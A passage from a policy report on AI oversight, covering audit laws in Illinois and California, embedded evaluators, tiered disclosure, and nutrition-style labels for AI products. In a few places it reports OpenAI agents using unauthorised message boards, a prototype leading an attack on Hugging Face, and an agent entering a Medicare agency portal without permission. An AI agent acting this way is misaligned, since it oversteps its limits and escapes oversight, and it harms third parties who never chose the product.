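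OpenAI deserves credit for letting outsiders in while its own investigation was still going on, and METR's findings were unflattering. But the terms would be unusual in aviation, where an airline doesn't choose which days crash investigators may examine, and doesn't edit their report. METR couldn't insist on better terms, but it could publish the limitations of its work, which gave OpenAI a reason to fill some of the gaps.

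### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois will be the first US state to require an outside check (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped this and other requirements to reduce opposition, according to a California Assembly analysis.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's Act, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The developer can pay for the work, but the payment can't depend on the findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a firm that sells other services to the developer could also audit it.

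The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act, and any other material the auditor reasonably needs. But the developer can require the auditor to read this material on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. These rules protect secrets, but an auditor who leaves without notes will find it harder to write a detailed report or defend it later.

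The audit checks compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports and internal use. It doesn't assess whether a model is safe, and it doesn't cover incident reporting, which is in a different section of the Act. If Heron's developer promised only to "consider" stronger protections after a high score, an auditor might find that the company complied by holding a meeting to consider them. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority, and may find weaknesses there even when the company has technically kept its promises.

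Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If they ask to see the report, the developer can still redact it. Another part of the Act exempts unredacted audit reports from the state's freedom of information law when officials hold them, so legislators seem to have expected that some would reach the state. But the Act gives officials no clear right to demand one, so the auditor may know about a serious problem that the attorney general can't see.

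California has started by regulating the auditors. CIO Dive reports that Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the register must open by 1 January 2029, a year after the Illinois audits begin. From then on, nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit in California without registering. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

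Legislators weakened one of the rules on independence. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law, according to its summary, bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hoped to be hired soon afterward would have a reason to be lenient.

The register doesn't require anyone to have an audit. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version of the bill defined a covered audit as one that a state law requires an independent auditor to carry out. If the final law keeps that definition, the register may have little effect on frontier developers at first, because SB 53 requires no audit.

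### Evaluators inside the companies

An investigator who already works inside the company could notice problems earlier than one who arrives after an incident and has to work with whatever evidence is left. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same.

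Neither company appears to have published the terms these evaluators will work under. Later in September, both signed a voluntary White House accord that covers external auditors, according to the Associated Press. But an auditor who reviews a company's controls may not see its daily work.

The METR investigation suggests that an embedded evaluator should be able to choose what to examine, including training runs, and use any model before the company shuts it down. The evaluator should also be free to publish a finding, or at least to announce that the company has blocked one. With that access, an evaluator at OpenAI in May might have seen agents using unauthorised message boards two months before the attack.

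Working inside a company also makes it harder to stay independent. METR worried about its relationship with OpenAI after only six days there, and someone who spends a year with the same colleagues would probably feel more pressure. An evaluator who helps design a safeguard shouldn't be the one to judge it. The companies could reduce both problems by rotating evaluators and having someone outside appoint and pay them.

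### Whether confidentiality shields companies

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues for tiered disclosure. It draws on a workshop where 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk and governance discussed how to estimate the chance that an AI system will cause severe harm. Critics of confidential reporting suspect that it mainly protects companies from embarrassment, lawsuits and regulation.

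A risk model of this kind breaks a possible disaster into steps. For a cyberattack, the steps might be finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it, avoiding detection and stealing data. The modeller then estimates how likely an attacker is to succeed at each step with help from AI. Publishing the steps lets outsiders check whether the company has missed one. Publishing the estimates is riskier, because a low figure for avoiding detection could show defenders where to concentrate but also attackers which problem they most need to solve.

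Participants supported sharing general lessons widely and giving sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies. Some suggested that the level of detail should depend on each recipient's security clearance or legal responsibilities. Even in the paper, it isn't always clear which details are too sensitive to share widely. Jackson and colleagues report that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to share than the numbers, but they also include some structural components among the details to reserve for trusted bodies.

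They don't assume that companies will use confidentiality honestly. They recommend independent evaluators who can challenge a developer's assessment with their own information, and they would not let one organisation both help a developer and audit it. They also suggest research into assigning evaluators at random. This would fix a problem with the Illinois audits, where a developer can choose the firm it expects to be most lenient. A register like California's could provide the list of qualified firms.

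The workshop also discussed legal protection for those who disclose a risk before anyone has fixed it. Such protection would shield companies in the way critics fear unless it covered only the act of disclosure.

Jackson and colleagues report expert opinion and don't test whether tiered disclosure makes anyone safer. The evidence from OpenAI is mixed. METR saw more than a thousand transcripts of raw reasoning that OpenAI would almost certainly not have published, and the public learned far more about the attack as a result. But OpenAI set the period METR could investigate, and it removed information about the main model's training that could matter for safety.

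Confidentiality is easiest to defend when an independent party receives the withheld information and can publicly disagree with the company. The Illinois Act already requires developers to keep an unredacted copy of each audit report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards. Legislators could let the attorney general read that copy under the same security rules as the auditor, without releasing any more of it to rivals or attackers.

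## Short labels for buyers and users, and the limits of the comparison

Auditors and officials read long documents as part of their job, but a hospital's purchasing committee may have an afternoon to read about an AI product, and a patient about a minute. Several organisations have therefore tried to put the main facts on one page. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a US government report, describes an AI nutrition label as a brief, standardised and comparable account of the most important facts about a model, though making labels brief has proved much easier than making them comparable.

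### Labels for datasets and business software

The Dataset Nutrition Label, which Sarah Holland, Ahmed Hosny and colleagues proposed in 2018, covers a model's training data, which is comparable to a food's ingredients, rather than the model. It gives a dataset's source and licence, describes each variable, summarises the values, and shows how the variables relate to one another and to outside data such as a census. Someone who knows the dataset writes the descriptions, and software produces the statistics. The label is meant for data scientists deciding whether to train a model on the data. For a table of loan applications, it could show that very few applicants came from one district. It is less clear what it would list for trillions of words of web text, because they aren't organised into variables.

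In mid-2023 Twilio, which sells software for sending messages and making calls, launched AI Nutrition Facts, a label that looks like the panel on a food packet. It wanted a label that its less technical customers could read. According to *AI nutrition labels* (2025), an article from the Swiss business school IMD, the label covers which language models a product uses, how it handles customers' data, how it should behave and what its limitations are. Twilio fills in the label itself, and a product that uses generative AI can't move beyond the pilot stage without one. Customers usually see the label before any detailed technical or privacy review.

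IMD reports that customers have responded well and that outsiders, including a science museum in San Francisco, have downloaded the template. But it gives no example of a customer who chose differently because of the label. The fields would help a buyer who worries about where customers' data goes, but not one who wants the more accurate of two products.

NVIDIA, IBM and a group called Open Ethics have their own templates. A shopper can compare two cereals because both companies have to use the same panel. If every AI supplier designs its own template, the buyer has to work out whether two differently worded entries mean the same thing.

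### Labels for health AI

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group of hospitals, AI suppliers and others, has a common template called the Applied Model Card. Suppliers use it to list a product's intended use and patients, uses they advise against, known risks and biases, the data behind the product, maintenance plans, and test results for usefulness, fairness and safety. The main readers are hospital committees, which otherwise have to piece these facts together from technical papers and sales presentations.

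CHAI's *Health AI “Nutrition Label” Advances* (2025) announced the support of 36 organisations (12 health systems, 19 suppliers and five others). CHAI also planned a registry where hospitals could look up the cards for a field of medicine, and Duke Health was the first health system to join. This is evidence of interest, but the announcement has no count of committees that had used a card to choose a product.

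Federal rules required a similar card for almost two years. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified electronic health records. From January 2025, companies that sold certified record software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 facts about the tool. These included who built and paid for it, which patients it was for, what data it was trained on, how well it performed, and how it would be maintained and monitored. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that users had to be able to open a plain-language description within the software. In a letter defending the requirement, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared these cards to nutrition labels.

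The requirement ends on 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets the rules for certified record software, published its decision in October. *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, in The National Law Review, lists the 31 facts and the related risk management duties among the deletions. ONC relied partly on developers' reports that most clinicians didn't use the cards. It also argued that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for rules against discrimination.

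The developers who reported that nobody read the cards also had to pay to produce them, but their claim is plausible. A doctor on a night shift has little time to look up how a sepsis alert was validated. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) argues that the doctor was never the main reader, and that the cards mattered to the people who buy and oversee a hospital's software. A large majority of public comments on the proposal opposed removing the cards. The American Hospital Association also asked ONC to keep them, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

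The number of clinicians who open a card doesn't show how much the card affects which tools they use. If a committee of eight reads the card before buying a tool for 3,000 clinicians, the card may determine what all of them use, even if none of them ever opens it. Evidence about how committees used the cards would have been more relevant than evidence about clinicians.

A hospital can still demand the same 31 facts in its contract, and some developers may keep supplying them. Negotiating for them will be easier for a large hospital group than for a rural clinic with little bargaining power. ONC doesn't expect customers to pay less in return. According to The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), ONC's estimates assume that developers will invest their savings in new technology.

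### Trading cards for frontier models

These health cards mostly cover tools with a narrow purpose. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, tried to summarise frontier models on cards the size of a Pokémon card. They collected 22 model and system cards totalling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or roughly two hours of reading. Campsie and colleagues wanted their short cards to help researchers and policymakers, as well as members of the public who can't tell a real advance from a new set of numbers.

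The resulting website, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, has 28 cards for models from nine companies. The card for GPT-6 Astra has an overall capability score of 99, three areas of strength, a short description of what the model does well and badly, and its results on leading benchmarks. Readers can compare cards side by side and look for gaps in the companies' safety evidence. Free Systems fills in the cards, so a developer can't leave out a field that makes its model look bad. But Free Systems depends on what developers and testers have published.

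The ARC-AGI-3 score on the Astra card shows how hard the job is. The card gives the model 99.9 on this test, in which models have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, without naming the test setup next to the score. ARC Prize, which runs the test, got this result with a setup that included features OpenAI designed to manage the model's memory. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup that ARC Prize uses to compare companies. Both results are genuine, but a rival that scored 70% with the standard setup would look much worse than Astra on these cards, even though it did better under the same conditions.

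Free Systems could fix this by adding a line about the setup, but with enough such lines the card would start to turn back into a system card. Campsie and colleagues recognise that this problem arises because companies run different tests, or the same test under different conditions. They tested whether the most useful facts would fit on a small card. To find out whether the card works, someone would have to give people two cards and a task, and check whether they choose the more suitable model.

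### How accurate are labels that companies write themselves?

App stores provide the best large-scale test of self-declared technology labels. Apple has required privacy labels since December 2020, and Google introduced its own version in 2022. Developers declare what data their apps collect and how they use it, and neither store checks every declaration before publishing it.

In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Konrad Kollnig and colleagues examined 1,759 iPhone apps. Of the apps whose developers claimed to collect no data, about 80% contained tracking software, and about 69% contacted a known tracking company as soon as someone opened them. The second figure is stronger evidence against those claims, because an app can contain tracking software without using it.

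The Mozilla Foundation's *See No Evil* (2023) compared the Google labels of 40 popular apps with their privacy policies and found discrepancies for nearly 80% of the apps. Google objected that a company's privacy policy often covers several products, so it needn't match the label for one app. That is a fair criticism of Mozilla's method, but it doesn't apply to Kollnig's team, which observed what apps did.

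Some of the errors were honest mistakes. Tianshi Li and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 iPhone app developers as they filled in labels and found that some declared too little and others too much. Developers misunderstood Apple's definitions or didn't know what outside code in their apps was doing. An AI company that builds on someone else's model has the same difficulty, because it may have to copy the supplier's claims without being able to check them.

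AI labels would probably be harder to check than privacy labels. Anyone with the right skills can install an app and record which companies it contacts. An outsider who doubts a developer's claim about biological weapons may need a version of the model without safeguards, which only the developer can provide. If self-declared privacy labels are often wrong even though outsiders can check them, there is little reason to trust self-declared AI labels more.

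### Where AI differs from food and medicine

The table compares the conditions that make consumer labels useful with the position of frontier AI.

| Condition | Food | Medicine | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable contents | A recipe that varies a little between batches | A fixed active ingredient and dose | Behaviour that changes with instructions, tools and safeguards |
| Agreed units | Grams and calories per serving | Milligrams, and side effects per number of patients | Benchmark scores that depend on the version and setup |
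| Standard tests | Laboratory analysis that inspectors can repeat | Trials that a regulator reviews | Mostly tests that each developer chooses and runs |
| Approval of wording | Fixed format, with checks after sale | A regulator approves the text before sale | The developer writes the text without needing approval |
| Reader's decision | Whether to buy or eat it | Whether and how to take it, often with a doctor's advice | Anything from homework help to control of payments |
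| Change after sale | A new recipe gets a new label | The company needs permission to change the approved text | The developer can change the model or safeguards at any time |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly the person who eats it | Mostly the patient | Users, people affected by a deployer's choices, and strangers |

The first three differences make a short AI label hard to fill in. A yogurt contains the same amount of sugar whoever eats it, but a hospital that connects a model to its patient records has made a product that the developer never tested. Safety also has no standard unit like the gram. A company could report the share of harmful requests that its model refuses, but another company might test with easier requests and get a better score for a less safe model.

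Standards could improve some of this. According to NTIA, Meta published the sources of LLaMA's training data, including 67% from one collection of web pages, but described Llama 2's data only as a new mix of public sources. A required field for training data would have prevented that. It couldn't, however, create a good measurement where none exists. NTIA also points out that when today's documents leave something out, readers often can't tell whether the company is hiding it or doesn't know it.

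A regulator could also approve the label's wording, as medicine regulators do. That would catch misleading claims if the regulator could see the underlying tests. The EU already requires developers to give downstream providers specific facts, but nobody has to approve them before release.

The lack of one clear decision for a label to inform is harder to fix. Someone allergic to nuts can look for nuts on a packet, but no equivalent entry tells a student, a programmer and a hospital whether to use GPT-6 Astra. A single safety grade would be unhelpful because a fault that ruins one use may not matter for another. For example, a student can check an invented quotation before submitting an essay, but a hospital may be unable to catch an invented dose before a nurse gives it to a patient.

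AI models can change after they are sold, so buyers need continuing notices and records. The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes a US purchasing rule, effective from 19 October 2026, that covers notices of changes to language models in systems handling government data. Contractors stay responsible even when another company controls the model, so they need their suppliers to tell them about changes. These notices would help an agency more than a label printed on the day of purchase.

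Buyers also need to know how a system performs once people rely on it. Nonalgorithmic cites records from a Medicare trial that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians then approved more than half of the rest, raising the share to 84%. A label written before the trial could not have included these results.

### Harm to people who never chose the product

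Even a perfect label on an AI model would give too little protection against severe misuse. Food labels help buyers protect themselves. Someone with high blood pressure, for example, can check the sodium figure on a soup and choose another. But if a criminal uses an AI model to attack a water company, the people who lose their water may never have used or heard of the model, and reading its label wouldn't have protected them.

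This has already happened on a smaller scale. An unreleased OpenAI prototype led the attack on Hugging Face, which was not a customer for that model. An OpenAI agent also got into the statistics portal of the Australian agency that runs Medicare, though the agency hadn't chosen to let it in. A label on the model would not have helped either organisation.

Even a customer who reads the label may have little reason to care. Suppose that misuse of a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an outbreak that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year, enough to justify expensive safeguards. But if the risk is spread evenly over 8 billion people, each person's yearly risk of death is about 1 in 800 million. A customer who switched to a safer model would still face that risk, because the dangerous model would still be available to everyone else.

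Some customers would prefer the riskier product. A virologist might choose a model with weaker safeguards because it refuses fewer legitimate questions. An attacker who learned from a label that one model's safeguards were unusually weak would know which model to use. The warning could therefore increase the danger, which a sodium warning on soup does not do.

Shoppers do sometimes pay to protect others, for example by buying free-range eggs or Fairtrade coffee. If a tenth of customers stop buying eggs from caged hens, farmers will probably keep fewer hens in cages. But an attacker can still use a dangerous AI model after a tenth of its customers have abandoned it. Preventing that harm depends on stopping the few worst users, whose choices a label is least likely to improve.

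Antibiotics pose a similar problem. A leaflet can help a patient take the drug properly, but overuse breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. Many governments therefore require a prescription instead of relying on patients to read about resistance and restrain themselves. For severe AI misuse, the equivalent would be security requirements, limits on who can use certain capabilities, or a power to stop a release. Disclosure can't replace such measures, but it can help officials decide when to use them.

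Many label readers fall between those who bear all the risk themselves and those whose choices put only strangers at risk. A hospital, for example, chooses a tool whose mistakes harm its patients, but it has a professional duty to them and can be sued if it ignores a warning. It therefore has good reason to act on a label for their benefit. A model's ordinary customers don't have a comparable duty to everyone an attacker might harm.

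### Labels that change the product

A label can protect people who never read it if it leads the producer to improve the product, as Chile's warnings did with yogurt. Similarly, a required label that embarrassed a developer into strengthening its safeguards would protect potential victims everywhere, including people who had never used the model. This effect is the best reply to the argument about third parties, and it can occur even if only journalists and competitors read the label.

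Twilio's label shows how this might begin inside a company. A team must describe how its product handles data before it can leave the pilot stage, so it has to find out, and it may discover a problem in the process. But this requirement isn't evidence that the product improved. Studies of food labels separated changes in what shoppers chose from changes to the food itself. None of the AI labels has been in use long enough, with good enough records, to repeat those studies.

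Labels may also have a weaker effect on severe misuse. Chile's food companies changed their recipes partly because customers who cared about their own health might buy something else. Customers have less reason to stop using a model because it endangers strangers, so the pressure on developers would have to come from governments, insurers, investors or the press.

A developer that runs its own test can also improve the score without improving the model. Many Chilean manufacturers cut sugar to just below the legal limit, but they did have to remove the sugar, because an inspector could test the yogurt. An AI developer that wanted to stay below a danger threshold could give the model fewer attempts, give easier questions to the experts the model is compared with, or test the model with a jailbreak it had already fixed. A label would create a better incentive if an independent party chose the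 test and ran it on the model customers use.

### The case for medicine's layers

The documents used for medicines may be a better example to copy than the food label. NTIA wanted several accounts of the same AI system, at different levels of detail, so that everyone from the general public to research experts could understand it. Medicines are already documented this way, and AI models in the EU could be too. The EU's Model Report could roughly match the medicine dossier, its documentation for downstream providers the prescribing information, and a short page for users the leaflet.

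Tiered information sharing answers the complaint that a short label leaves out too much, because each reader can get more detail elsewhere. It can also better protect people who would never buy the model. Most patients never see a medicine's dossier, but it protects them because a regulator reads it and can refuse to approve the medicine. A regulator with the same power over AI could consider harm to people other than buyers, which a customer reading a label has little reason to do.

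Developers can copy medicine's documents without accepting the controls that make them trustworthy. Those controls include an independent public assessment, approval of the short text, and a duty to add warnings when new problems emerge. The EU has some of these controls for AI, and California has fewer. Calling a system card a "leaflet" would be misleading if the same company chose the tests, wrote the text and decided when to change it.

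A doctor usually knows why a patient is taking a medicine, and a pharmacist can notice a dangerous combination, but someone who opens a chatbot at home has no such adviser. The developer must therefore build some protection into the product, because a page of warnings elsewhere on its website won't provide it. For example, the chatbot could ask about other medicines before it answers a question about a dose.

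### Where a short label makes sense

The comparison with food works best for products that do one job. *A Comprehensive Labeling Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)-Based Medical Devices* (Gerke, 2025) proposes two labels for medical AI: a detailed "AI Facts" panel and a simpler one modelled on front-of-package food labels, with an app to help people use them. The FDA had authorised more than a thousand such devices by 2025. A device that looks for broken wrists on X-rays has a defined task, so a regulator could require every supplier to report missed fractures and false alarms on the same set of images.

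For a general-purpose model, the label should cover a particular product built with it. Suppose a company uses Heron, the invented frontier model, to summarise hospital discharge notes. A useful label for the purchasing committee might read:

> **Use:** This tool drafts summaries of adult discharge notes in English. It is not for children or for choosing treatment.
>
> **Test:** In a test on 2,000 notes from three hospitals, 46 drafts omitted a current medicine and 7 invented one. The error rate was twice as high for patients taking more than ten medicines.
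>
> **Safeguard:** A clinician must check the medicine list before sending the summary.
>
> **Check:** An independent hospital laboratory checked version 3.2 in September 2026.
>
> **Changes:** The supplier will warn customers 30 days before changing the model, except for urgent security fixes.

The committee could compare this product with another tested on the same notes, or decide that patients with complicated prescriptions need a different process. It could also ask for the full test report. The label wouldn't help anyone judge whether Heron could assist a bioterrorist, and it shouldn't include a reassuring line on the subject.

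Regulators could improve such a label by adopting several practices from food and medicine regulation. They could require unfavourable figures as well as favourable ones, fix the units and test conditions, and check a sample of products themselves. Before making the format compulsory, they could give draft labels to 20 purchasing staff and ask each to find the error rate, explain when not to use the product, and choose between two suppliers. If most chose the wrong supplier, the label would probably need more than a clearer typeface.
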